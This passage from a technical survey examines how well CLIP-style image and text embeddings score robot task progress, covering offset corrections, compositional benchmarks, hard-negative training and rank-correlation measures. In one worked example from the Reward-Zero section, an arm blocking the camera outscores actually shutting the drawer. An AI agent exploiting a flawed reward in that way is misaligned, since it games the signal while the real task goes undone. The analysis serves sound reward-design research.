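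| Frame | Offset *m*·*g* | Frame's own part *v*·*g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Half-shut | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Shut | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Removing the offset lowers all three scores by 0.05 but doesn't change their order or the differences in score between frames. A planner with this one goal would therefore choose the same actions, and an agent rewarded for the change in score would get the same rewards.

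The offset does matter when the goal changes. Suppose that for "an open drawer" the offset is 0.10 and the shut frame's own part is 0.15. The shut frame then scores 0.25 for the wrong sentence and 0.23 for the right one, although its own part is higher for the right one. A success threshold of 0.22, which works for the first sentence, would classify the shut drawer as open.

Mixing image and text goals causes a larger distortion. The start frame might have a similarity of 0.85 to a goal image of the shut drawer, since most of the picture is the same, and the shut frame might have 0.95. If a program accepts a frame when it matches either the goal image or the sentence well enough, the image similarity determines every result. In a weighted sum, the offsets don't change the order of the frames, but the term that varies more between frames has more influence, whatever the nominal weights.

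Subtracting the offset and then rescaling the embeddings to length 1 can change the order of the frames' scores. In the table, the half-shut and shut frames have 0.14 and 0.18 left after the subtraction. If *v* has length 0.5 for the half-shut frame and 0.8 for the shut one, perhaps because someone switched on a lamp, rescaling gives 0.28 and 0.23, so the half-shut frame now scores higher. Liang, Zhang and colleagues rescaled after every shift, so their experiments changed more than the level of the scores.

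### Similarity between two images

Using a goal image avoids the gap, because both embeddings then come from the same network. But CLIP's loss never compares two images directly. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, argue that this leaves image-to-image similarity poorly calibrated. They tested this claim on retrieval, the task of finding images related to a query image. For each query image, they searched for an artificial word that, placed after "a photo of", gave a text embedding close to the image's embedding. They then used that text embedding as the query in place of the image embedding.

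This raised mean average precision, which measures how highly the correct images are ranked, from 39.2 to 41.2 for a small CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one, averaged over 15 datasets. The artificial word contains only information from the image embedding, so they attribute the gain to comparing text with images, as CLIP's training does. When they used the same method to turn an image-text task into an image-image one, the small model's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%.

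Herzog and Wang dispute this diagnosis. On an easy set of cat and dog photographs, retrieval by image similarity scored 87.1 with CLIP but 81.8 with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Two photographs can be alike in many ways besides the animal, and a query image doesn't specify which similarity matters. They argue that an artificial word helps because it reduces the picture to its main subject. To test this, they kept only the directions in which sentences such as "a photo of a dog" vary most, and compared images within those. This raised the small CLIP model's average from 41.6 to 49.0 on a slightly different collection of datasets, compared with 42.9 for the artificial word. The same projection made retrieval worse when the task was to match the weather or the time of day in driving scenes.

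They also argue that the image-text scores determine the image-image scores. In a space of *d* dimensions, an image's scores against *d* texts give *d* equations for the *d* coordinates of its embedding. This requires the text embeddings to point in *d* independent directions, but Yi and colleagues found unused directions in CLIP's caption embeddings, which casts doubt on the argument. Two images could differ only along an unused direction and get the same score against every caption, even though the difference made them less similar to each other.

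The retrieval evidence favours Herzog and Wang, since an encoder trained on images alone has the same weakness. Scoring against a goal image is still difficult, though. A half-shut drawer and a shut one have the same main subject, so a projection onto main subjects may well discard the difference that matters for the task. Without the projection, the score also changes with the lamp and the position of the arm.

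### Delta features

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, compare changes instead of states. The user specifies a starting state *G*₀ as well as a goal *G*, as two pictures or two sentences ("a closed microwave", "an open microwave"). With ψ for the encoder, *X*₀ for the robot's first frame and *X*ₜ for its current one, the score is

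$$\mathrm{sim}\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G)-\psi(G_0)\big)$$

where sim is cosine similarity or negative Euclidean distance. Any offset shared by all images cancels in the first difference, and any offset shared by all sentences cancels in the second.

Cosine similarity also discards the size of the change. In the three-number drawer example from the first section, with the start frame also serving as *G*₀, the half-finished frame scores 0.76 and the finished one 0.98, compared with 0.48 and 0.96 under plain cosine. A frame that had moved 1% of the way straight towards the goal would already score 1, and the start frame has no score because a zero vector has no direction. Euclidean distance keeps the size, since it is equivalent to adding the change between the two goal descriptions to the robot's first frame and measuring how far the current frame is from the result.

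In a simulated kitchen, averaged over three encoders, delta features did best for both types of goal, with cosine similarity for image goals and Euclidean distance for text goals. The measure behind this comparison is itself sensitive to offsets, however. It turns the scores into shares of their total and compares these with an ideal in which the goal frames split everything equally. Suppose there are two frames and the one that shows the goal scores 0.30 and the other 0.20. The shares are 60% and 40%, an average error of 0.4. Subtracting 0.15 from both scores changes the shares to 75% and 25% and cuts the error to 0.25, though the order of the frames is the same. Some of the advantage of delta features on this measure may therefore be calibration. (The same researchers also tested retrieval, which depends on order.)

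### Goal-baseline regularisation

Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" alongside "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let **b**, **g** and **s** be the embeddings of the baseline, the goal and the current frame, all of length 1, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. Their reward is

$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

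where proj_*L* **s** is the point on the line nearest to **s**, and the strength α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the projection disappears, and since ‖**s** − **g**‖² = 2 − 2**s**·**g**, the reward is 1 − (1 − **s**·**g**) = **s**·**g**, which is plain cosine similarity.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of α. Take **b** = (1, 0), **g** = (0, 1) and a frame **s** = (0.6, 0.8). The line runs in the direction **g** − **b** = (−1, 1), and the projection is

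$$\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{b}+\frac{(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b})}{\|\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\|^2}(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b})=(1,0)+\frac{1.2}{2}(-1,1)=(0.4,\,0.6)$$

A second frame, (−0.6, 0.8), has the same cosine similarity to the goal, 0.8, but is less like the baseline. Its projection is (−0.2, 1.2).

| Strength α | Blended point, first frame | Reward, first frame | Reward, second frame |
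|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The regularised reward can separate the two frames, which plain cosine similarity can't do. The squared distance from frame to goal has a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it, and regularisation multiplies the perpendicular part by (1 − α)². When α = 1, only the position along the line affects the reward. Among frames whose projections fall short of the goal, the ranking then depends on **s**·**g** − **s**·**b**, which is how much more similar the frame is to the goal sentence than to the baseline sentence.

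The level of the reward also changes a great deal with α. Take a case where the goal and baseline sentences have a similarity of 0.9, and a frame scores 0.25 against the goal and 0.23 against the baseline. The frame's reward is 0.25 at α = 0 and 0.98 at α = 1, so a threshold chosen at one value of α won't work at another.

Rocamonde and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between CLIP's rewards and human labels for a simulated humanoid that had to kneel. Regularisation reduced the distance for all four sizes of CLIP they tested, and most for the small ones. Intermediate regularisation strengths mostly did better than 0 or 1, which fits their warning that the line between the embeddings of two sentences may miss something relevant. The labels only distinguish kneeling from not kneeling, so the result doesn't show whether the score rises steadily as the humanoid gets closer to kneeling. MountainCar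 provides some evidence on steady progress, since regularisation gave the score a usable slope up the hill once the scene had realistic textures. In CartPole, regularisation made little difference.

### The baseline penalty in Reward-Zero

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the robot's first frame *s*₀ as the baseline and penalise similarity to it:

$$\Phi(s)=\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(s),f_T(g)\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(s),f_I(s_0)\big)$$

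Here *f*_I and *f*_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, and α is 0.7. In this formula, setting α = 1 removes the correction. The formula combines an image-text similarity with an image-image similarity, and the second can vary far more, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

| Frame | Similarity to text goal | Similarity to first frame | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.160 |
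| Drawer shut | 0.25 | 0.90 | −0.095 |
| Drawer untouched, arm in front of the camera | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.085 |

Blocking the camera scores higher than finishing the task, because the penalty rewards any visible change.

The full reward also includes a completion bonus with a fixed threshold, which at the default settings is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(−10(Φ − 0.7))). For the shut drawer above, that is about 0.0004, so the bonus is negligible. Even a perfect match to the text goal would give Φ at most 0.7, unless the frame had a negative similarity to the first frame. A threshold of 0.7 would suit the similarity between two texts, which is how the same paper first defines Φ, but it needs rescaling for CLIP's image-text scores.

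Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues say the penalty helps in practice. Their frame-ordering test compares CLIP plus the penalty with a system that writes captions, but it includes no run of CLIP alone, so it can't show what the penalty contributed.

### Calibration and fine distinctions

Narrowing the gap between image and text embeddings has produced little or no gain in accuracy. Liang, Zhang and colleagues shifted the embeddings by a range of amounts on five classification tasks and reported the best result for each. The largest improvement was on satellite images, where a smaller gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. Accuracy on the other four tasks rose by less than one percentage point, and on three of these it was highest with a gap larger than the original.

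Mistretta and colleagues closed the gap by training CLIP further at a temperature of 1. Replacing the query image with an artificial word then no longer helped, which they take as a sign of better calibration between images. But retrieval by image similarity scored only 27.0, against 39.3 for a model given the same extra training at CLIP's usual temperature. Yi and colleagues argue that shifting all the embeddings by the average difference distorts their distribution, and propose rotating one subspace onto the other or projecting both onto the directions they share. They prove that either method can align matching pairs perfectly, but a caption that fits both a half-shut and a shut drawer still can't be used to tell them apart.

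None of these corrections can separate two frames that the encoder maps to the same point. A projection can do more than a shift because it gives extra weight to a difference already in the embedding, as in the example with two frames. If the difference is very faint, this may not be enough. Rocamonde and colleagues also tried regularisation on three poses that their humanoid had failed to learn. A strength of 0.2 made no clear difference, and higher strengths made the results worse. Two of the poses, arms crossed and hands on hips, look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect CLIP cannot tell them apart.

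## Controlled tests of spatial relations, counts and small changes of state

Shifting or projecting embeddings only helps if they already contain the difference that matters. Researchers can test this by giving an encoder two pictures or two captions that differ in a single detail and checking whether the scores reflect it. They built several such tests between 2022 and 2024, mostly with CLIP in mind, and most of the encoders they tested date from 2021 to 2023.

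### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 handmade puzzles, each with two photographs and two captions made of the same words. One caption reads "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", for instance, and the other swaps the lightbulb and the plants. A model passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for both photographs, and the image test if it scores the right photograph higher for both captions. Random scores pass each test 25% of the time, because it requires two correct choices. To pass the group test, a model must pass both, which means both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores do this 16.7% of the time, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four scores meet that condition.

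| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8% |

The image test is the closest to scoring progress, because it holds the sentence fixed and compares pictures. CLIP's result is below chance, which can happen when one photograph scores higher than the other under both captions, so that CLIP gets one of the two choices right but still fails the puzzle. CLIP picked the right photograph for at most (100 + 10.5)/2 ≈ 55% of the captions, which assumes it never got both choices wrong.

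Some of the puzzles use two photographs from the same series, with the same people, background and lighting. CLIP failed the image test on all of them, while people passed it on 91%. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the models' image encoders may be too weak to tell such similar pictures apart. This is worrying for robotics because consecutive frames from a robot's camera are even more alike.

Winoground also measures other abilities. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the puzzles needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. But CLIP can do well in this format. In 26 puzzles the swap changes both objects and relations, often by turning a noun into a verb ("presenting the watch" and "watching the present"). CLIP passed the text test on 81% of these, slightly more than people did.

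Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test, ARO, with more than 50,000 cases from annotated photographs. The model gets one picture and has to choose between a correct caption and a rearranged one, so chance is 50%. CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations ("the dog is behind the tree") and 61% on verbs. It scored 62% on attributes, where the wrong caption swaps two descriptions (a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door). BLIP, another image-text model, reached 88% on attributes but only 66% on spatial relations. A separate test of word order offered one correct caption and four scrambled ones, so chance was 20%. CLIP scored 46% on one collection of photographs and 59% on another.

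Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, such as "the grass is eating the horse", so a model might reject them without using the picture. This is a known problem with tests of this type. For example, GPT-1, a language model that takes no images, scored 27 points above chance on the spatial questions in an earlier test.

### Moving an object around a table

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, avoided that problem by taking their own photographs with a tripod. Their dataset, What's Up, has 205 sets of four pictures. Each set shows a household object either on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table or chair, or in front of, behind and on either side of a second object. Each position occurs equally often. For each picture, the model must choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

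Random guessing would score 25%. A small CLIP model scored 31.0% and a larger one 26.1%, while people got every picture right in a sample of 100. The best of the 18 models tested, a version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, scored 47.8%.

These tests mostly measure whether an encoder picks the best caption for one picture, while a robot's progress score has to rank many pictures against one caption. An encoder can do well at one task and fail at the other, as invented scores for two frames of a drawer show.

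| Frame | "an open drawer" | "a closed drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Drawer closed | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Both frames score higher with "a closed drawer" than with "an open drawer", so the caption test counts the open drawer as an error. Yet for each caption, the matching frame scores higher than the other frame. The opposite can happen too. Suppose the open frame scored 0.26 with "an open drawer" and 0.25 with "a closed drawer", and the closed frame scored 0.28 and 0.29. Every caption choice would be correct, but a robot with the goal "an open drawer" would get more reward for leaving the drawer closed.

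In the table, the error comes from the kind of caption offset described in the previous section. Kamath and colleagues checked for such offsets by subtracting each caption's average similarity to a large set of other photographs. This correction made little difference on What's Up, so constant offsets don't explain CLIP's poor result there. What's Up covers only the end points of a movement, so a model could separate "on" from "under" and still give no useful signal while the object moves from one to the other.

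Another of their experiments is relevant to goal images because it used only image embeddings. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of the mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If changes of position have a consistent direction in the embedding space, the result should be closer to the bowl on the table than to the other three bowl pictures. Averaged over four CLIP-type models, this worked for 9% of 7,200 combinations. The figure is probably below the 25% expected by chance because the four candidates include the picture of the bowl under the table. Its embedding is already part of the sum, and a result that barely moves from it counts as a failure.

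The same arithmetic with colours (red mug, yellow mug, yellow bowl) worked 61% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours colours, because Kamath and colleagues recoloured existing photographs digitally but had to take a new photograph for each position. They report that even JPEG compression noticeably changes CLIP's embeddings, so small accidental differences between photographs could have hurt the position results.

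The delta features of Cui and colleagues, which compare changes instead of states, depend on this type of consistency. If the goal pictures show a mug and the robot is moving a bowl, the 9% result suggests that the change between the goal pictures may not match the change between the robot's frames. The two changes are more likely to match when the object and scene are the same.

### Counting

A robot that has to put three blocks in a bin needs a score that rises with each block. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) introduced CountBench, a test with 60 captioned pictures for each number from two to ten. Random guessing among the nine numbers would be right 11% of the time. *CountCLIP* (2024), a small replication, measured 27.5% accuracy for an untuned small CLIP model.

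Captions that correctly state a count become much rarer in training data as the number rises. When Paiss and colleagues filtered a public collection of 400 million captioned images for captions with a correct spelled-out count, they found over 158,000 pictures for "two" and about 100 for "ten". For more than six objects, people tend to write "many" or "a group of". CLIP can also match a number in the caption to a number printed in the picture. Its results for "nine hearts" included a picture with the digit 9 and eleven hearts.

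The pictures in CountBench also differ in much more than the number of objects, so the test doesn't measure whether the score for "three blocks in a bin" rises as the second and third blocks go in.

### Pairs that CLIP cannot separate

The tests so far start from a detail that people chose. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) instead starts with pairs of images that have nearly the same embedding in CLIP. The researchers searched two large photograph collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's image encoder and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They selected 150 pairs, wrote questions about the visible differences (such as which way a dog is facing), and called the test MMVP. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

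The researchers then sorted the differences into nine categories, with 15 pairs of pictures in each, and wrote a short caption for each picture. A model gets credit for a pair if it matches both pictures to their captions, which would happen about a quarter of the time by guessing.

| Category | CLIP (large) | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
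| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of all nine | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

DFN is a CLIP-type model from 2023 with more carefully filtered training data. "State and condition" is the category closest to open and closed drawers, and larger and newer models clearly improved only in this category and colour. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 33.3%, below SigLIP with under 1 billion, so size alone was not the most important factor. Each category has only 15 pairs, so each pair is worth 6.7 points and a model's score in a single category is unreliable. The same DFN model scored 73.3% on state and condition at one image resolution and 53.3% at a higher one, a difference of three pairs. All these models predate SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, whose scores on the same pairs could be quite different.

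MMVP can't show that DINOv2 is the better encoder in general, because the search kept only pairs of pictures that DINOv2 had already separated. A search for pairs that are similar in DINOv2 but different in CLIP might also have found many. The 0.6 threshold also excludes the case that matters most for a robot. Two frames from a fixed camera, one with the drawer half-shut and one with it shut, are likely to be similar in DINOv2 too, so the test would have left them out.

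### Why training leaves these details out

CLIP's loss rewards a distinction only if it helps match pictures with captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much this matching depends on word order and layout. They shuffled the words in every caption of two standard photo collections and, in other runs, cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models still matched pictures and captions almost as well as before. A model can therefore do well at the task it was trained on without representing where things are.

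Kamath and colleagues found that common spatial prepositions such as "under" occur in 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. Even then, "left" may mean the viewer's left or the subject's, and the relation can often be guessed from the rest of the caption, as in "a house above water". CLIP also gets little practice in telling prepositions apart, because a batch of some 32,000 captions will hardly ever contain two that differ only in the preposition. It learns to distinguish dog breeds because a batch may contain several of them.

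A rough calculation shows that learning to distinguish prepositions would barely lower the training loss. Guessing at random among 32,000 captions gives a loss of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4. Suppose that one caption in a thousand shares its batch with another that differs only in the preposition. A model that narrows the choice to those two captions but can't tell them apart has an extra loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for that caption, which adds about 0.0007 to the average loss. Almost any other improvement to the model would lower the loss by more.

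### Hard negative captions

The obvious remedy is to add hard negatives to the training batch, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single respect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on captioned photographs, adding captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or verbs and placing similar-looking pictures in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on ARO's relations, up from CLIP's 63%, and 71% on its attributes, up from 62%. On the two word-order tests, scores rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%.

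These gains barely carried over to What's Up, where Kamath and colleagues measured 34.4% for NegCLIP and 31.0% for the original model. The most likely explanation is that NegCLIP learned to recognise rearranged sentences, which both its training and ARO involve. That skill helps little when the four captions are equally grammatical and only the picture shows which is correct.

Kamath and colleagues also trained CLIP with hard negatives for prepositions. They took 4 million LAION captions containing prepositions and added copies with the opposite preposition. CLIP couldn't fit this data at any of the sizes they tried. The loss stayed at 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the added captions, and the model gave the right caption and its opposite similar probabilities. They conclude that CLIP may need a different structure or more detailed supervision to learn these relations. But splitting the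 probability evenly between two captions gives a loss of only 0.69, so if 5.0 is an average per caption, something else also went wrong in training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a fundamental limit.

Rewording the goal can improve accuracy without any training. For pictures with one object behind another, open versions of CLIP scored 52% when the captions used "behind" and 67% when they used "in the background" (chance is 50%). The second phrase is far more common in captions. The image embedding must therefore contain some of the spatial information, even though captions with "behind" score near chance. Kamath and colleagues found no other common phrase with this effect.

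For counting, Paiss and colleagues trained CLIP with captions that state a wrong number ("six dogs" for a picture of three) and reported a significant improvement on CountBench. A small replication did not reproduce this. At its best point in training, its best model scored 28.9%, which is about seven more pictures correct than the untuned model. By the end of training, every version scored below the untuned model. However, the replication is a weak test of the method because it used 2,000 counting pictures instead of 200,000, and batches of 5 instead of 32,768.

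### Patch features and single vectors

Another possible cause is the step that reduces a picture to one vector. A few models can score how well a picture matches a caption either with or without this step. FLAVA, an image-text model from 2021, can compare one vector per picture with one per caption, or use further layers that relate parts of the picture to individual words. On Winoground's image test, it scored 13.5% with single vectors and 20.5% with the extra layers. For BLIP-2 on What's Up, the corresponding figures are 29.0% and 37.6%. Each pair of scores comes from the same pretrained model, which largely rules out differences in data, though the two parts of the model have different training objectives. Relating parts of the picture to words seems to add seven to nine points, but FLAVA still scores below chance on Winoground's image test.

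*Eyes Wide Shut?* also tests LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about a picture using the picture's patch embeddings. On MMVP, guessing would get both questions for a pair right 25% of the time, but LLaVA did so for only 5.5% of pairs with CLIP's patches. Increasing the number of patches from 256 to 576 raised this only to 6.0%, while replacing three quarters of the CLIP signal with that of DINOv2, which was trained with a different objective, raised it to 18.7%. Some gain was to be expected because the researchers chose pairs that are distinct in DINOv2, and 18.7% is still below chance. They also trained layers between the encoder and the language model, so the experiment doesn't show what plain similarity between patches would achieve.

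A robot planner can compare the current image with a goal image by adding up the squared differences over all the patches. If moving a small block changes 2 of 256 patches by a distance of 1 each, the block adds 2 to the total. A dimmer lamp that shifts every patch by 0.1 adds 256 × 0.01 = 2.56. The grid keeps the block's movement separate from the rest of the picture, but the lamp still adds more to the total. Comparing only the patches around the block would fix this, provided the planner has a way to identify those patches.

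### States that a robot has to tell apart

The differences that matter in manipulation are often smaller than any in these tests. If a camera's image is 224 pixels wide and covers one metre of table, one pixel corresponds to about 4.5 mm and one of DINOv2's 14-pixel-wide patches to about 6 cm. A peg 2 cm into its hole sits four or five pixels lower than a peg resting on top, so the difference can fall within one patch. A gripper holding a handle and one merely touching it may differ by a single pixel, or only in the force they apply, which a camera does not record. An open drawer is much easier to detect because it can change a large part of the image.

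Liang and colleagues (2026) used 1,117 real-robot videos to test whether 27 evaluators, including several recent models trained on robot data, could distinguish such look-alike states. Among other things, they contrasted movement that achieves its effect with movement that doesn't, and a result that lasts with one that the robot later undoes. The evaluators' moment-by-moment scores followed how far the execution had run more closely than the actual state of the task. When the decisive camera view was missing, no evaluator flagged its absence. If models trained on robot data have this weakness, there is little reason to expect a frozen encoder to avoid it.

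Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, directly measured how much an embedding reflects the scene and how much it reflects the phase of the task. They replayed the same robot movements in different simulated kitchens, aligned the recordings in time and divided them into 32 phases. A simple classifier then predicted each frame's phase from the five most similar embeddings. In a second test, it predicted which of four types of kitchen layout the frame came from.

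| Input to the classifier | Kitchen layout | Task phase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained embeddings | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| After training to predict actions | not reported | 20.3% |
| After training with an added contrastive loss | 93.6% | 22.9% |
| The robot's own state | 53.1% | 25.6% |

The embeddings come from a vision-language model, a larger network that processes several camera views together with a written instruction, so the figures don't apply directly to CLIP or DINOv2. The added loss pulls embeddings together when the robot's states, mainly the position and orientation of its gripper, are similar.

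Chance accuracy for the phase is about 3%, so the pretrained embeddings did no better than guessing. The test is strict, because predicting a neighbouring phase counts as an error, and even predictions from the robot's own state are right for only a quarter of the frames. The 99.6% is less informative than it looks, because Kim and colleagues defined the four layouts from clusters in a plot of these same embeddings, so a classifier based on nearby embeddings was almost bound to recover them.

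Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on robot actions, and the new loss added 2.6 points. The vision-language model stayed frozen and only a small network on top of it was trained, so the frozen model's output must already have contained the information about phase, even though similarity between embeddings did not reveal it. The probe also compares frames across kitchens, which resembles using a goal image from a different place. With a goal image from the same kitchen and a fixed camera, the layout is the same in every frame, so there are fewer other differences to obscure a small difference in phase.

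## Scoring recordings of successful and failed behaviour

A recording of a robot at work shows the small changes of state that matter in manipulation, along with other changes such as the arm's movement and shadows. Researchers can score each frame against a goal and compare the scores with what happened. This tests how an encoder handles ordinary behaviour, but because no agent is choosing actions to raise the score, it cannot reveal misleadingly high scores that only such an agent would find.

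### Finding goal frames in a simulated kitchen

Cui and colleagues tested their delta features, under the name ZeST, on recordings from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. They list five tasks: turning on the top or bottom burner, and opening the microwave, a hinged door or a sliding door. Their results cover six, apparently because they treat the left and right hinged doors separately. To get failures as well as successes, they added varying amounts of random noise to the actions of expert policies.

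For each goal, they ranked all the frames by their similarity to it and counted how many of the top 25 showed it. Each goal was given as an image from the same simulated kitchen, a photograph from the internet, a sketch or a sentence. They compared CLIP with two encoders trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ResNet50 was trained to classify the photographs, and MoCo was trained without labels.

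| Goal | CLIP, one task's recordings | CLIP, all tasks | MoCo, all tasks | ResNet50, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene image | 90.8% | 77.3% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Internet image | 60.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Sketch | 41.9% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 19.7% |
| Sentence | 9.8% | 0.0% | n/a | n/a |

The paper's headline result is a near 14-fold improvement over random choice. CLIP with internet images was right 37.0% of the time on the recordings of all tasks, which implies about 2.6% for random choice. This average hides very uneven results. All 25 frames were right for the left hinged door, 64% for the microwave and 54% for the sliding door, but only 4% for one burner knob and none for the other knob or the right hinged door. Neighbouring frames of a recording look almost the same, so the top 25 may come from only a few moments, and a task's score tends to be near 0% or 100%. The average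 is therefore based on much less evidence than the number of frames suggests.

Searching with sentences did worse than choosing frames at random. CLIP's top matches for a sentence were right 9.8% of the time, while an average of 11.4% of the frames in a task's recordings showed the goal. Most of the correct matches came from the right hinged door, where 46% were right. For the sliding door, a third of all frames showed the goal, but only 4% of the top 25 did. With internet images instead of a sentence, CLIP reached 80% on the same door, so the image embeddings distinguished the open door from the closed one, and the problem was in matching them to the sentence.

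CLIP did not keep its lead over the other encoders when Cui and colleagues repeated the test on real video of people opening things, filmed with hand-held cameras. When the clips covered several types of object and the goals were real frames, MoCo scored 54.7%, ResNet50 49.1% and CLIP 6.0%. CLIP had by far the most training data, so the amount of data alone does not determine which encoder works best. All three encoders date from 2021 or earlier.

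The top-25 measure covers only the best matches. Cui and colleagues tested intermediate progress separately, on table assembly, by plotting the similarity to each sub-goal over time. The curves were not clear enough to show when the robot had reached a sub-goal. Cui and colleagues also report that the scores are sensitive to the arm blocking the view. They limit the method to tasks with a noticeable visual change other than a change of position, which excludes pushing a block to a target, for example.

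### Learning from the scored recordings

Cui and colleagues then used the scores, with internet images as goals, to train a policy from the recordings alone. The policy was a decision transformer, a network that learns to predict actions from past observations and the reward that follows, so a user can request high-reward behaviour. It reached 90.8% of the expert's return when the goal images had high similarity, compared with 80.7% for plain imitation of the recordings and an average of 81.2% for the recordings themselves.

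The scores thus closed about half the gap between imitation and the expert, but this only required them to be generally higher in the better recordings. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues ranked the recordings by similarity, trained a reward model on the ranking and trained an agent to maximise the model's reward. The agent beat imitation on only two of the five tasks.

### Reward-Zero's test of frame order

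Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues tested intermediate progress on six recordings of successful behaviour in simulation, using four frames from each, taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. Two recordings show a drawer opening. The other four show a four-legged robot walking to a target, and an arm pushing a cube, inserting a peg and stacking one cube on another. A good score should rise from each frame to the next, which makes three rises per recording and 18 in all.

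CLIP with the first-frame penalty rose on 13 of the 18 steps (72%). The comparison system has a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters describe each frame and compares the description with the goal sentence. Its best version rose on 12 steps (67%), so CLIP's reported advantage is one step, but CLIP was about 400 times faster. Scores in random order would rise on nine steps on average, and on 13 or more only about 1% of the time.

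But the penalty makes it easier for the score to rise on steps that start from the first frame. The first frame has a similarity of 1 to itself, so it gets the full penalty of 0.3. A later frame with a similarity of 0.9 to it is penalised 0.03 less, whatever it shows, and would score lower only if its similarity to the goal sentence fell by more than 0.04. Six of the 18 steps start from the first frame. If the penalty accounts for a rise on all six, the score rose on seven of the other twelve, close to the six expected by chance. The same advantage applies to the test's other main result, that the score rose between the first and last frames in all six recordings.

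The score rose at every step in only two of the six recordings. The score worked best where a large part of the picture changed, as with the drawer. The peg was about 7 pixels across in CLIP's input and fitted inside one 32-pixel patch. The test contains no recording in which the robot fails, stalls or undoes its own work.

### Value-order correlation

With longer recordings, researchers usually summarise the order of the scores in one number. Value-order correlation is the rank correlation between a recording's scores and the times of its frames. It became common with Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method that shows a vision-language model the frames in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each. For *n* frames without ties,

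$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between a frame's position in time and its rank by score. The result runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect order).

Suppose five frames of a robot shutting a drawer score 0.20, 0.24, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The second and third frames are each one place out of order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation with frame order is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.9 if the last score were 0.90 instead of 0.31, even though the scores would then be nearly flat until the last frame.

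*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to compare ways of estimating progress with generative models. Its method shows a model the video up to a given moment, followed by a statement that the robot has completed the task, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the score. The authors tested the method on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of academic robot recordings, and on 497 successful recordings from their own ManiRewardBench.

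| Method and model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| GVL, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.572 | n/a |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.942 |
| TOPReward, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.430 | n/a |
| Robometer, trained on robot data | 0.838 | 0.858 |

These figures provide a reference point for similarity scores, although Chen and colleagues' main comparisons do not include CLIP, VIP, LIV or R3M. A frozen model can match one trained on robot data, but the result depends heavily on how its output is converted into a score. The same Qwen model gets 0.218 when asked for percentages and 0.874 when its probability for one word is used as the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that TOPReward does poorly with Gemini partly because Gemini's interface imposes a chat format.

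### Why expert recordings flatter a score

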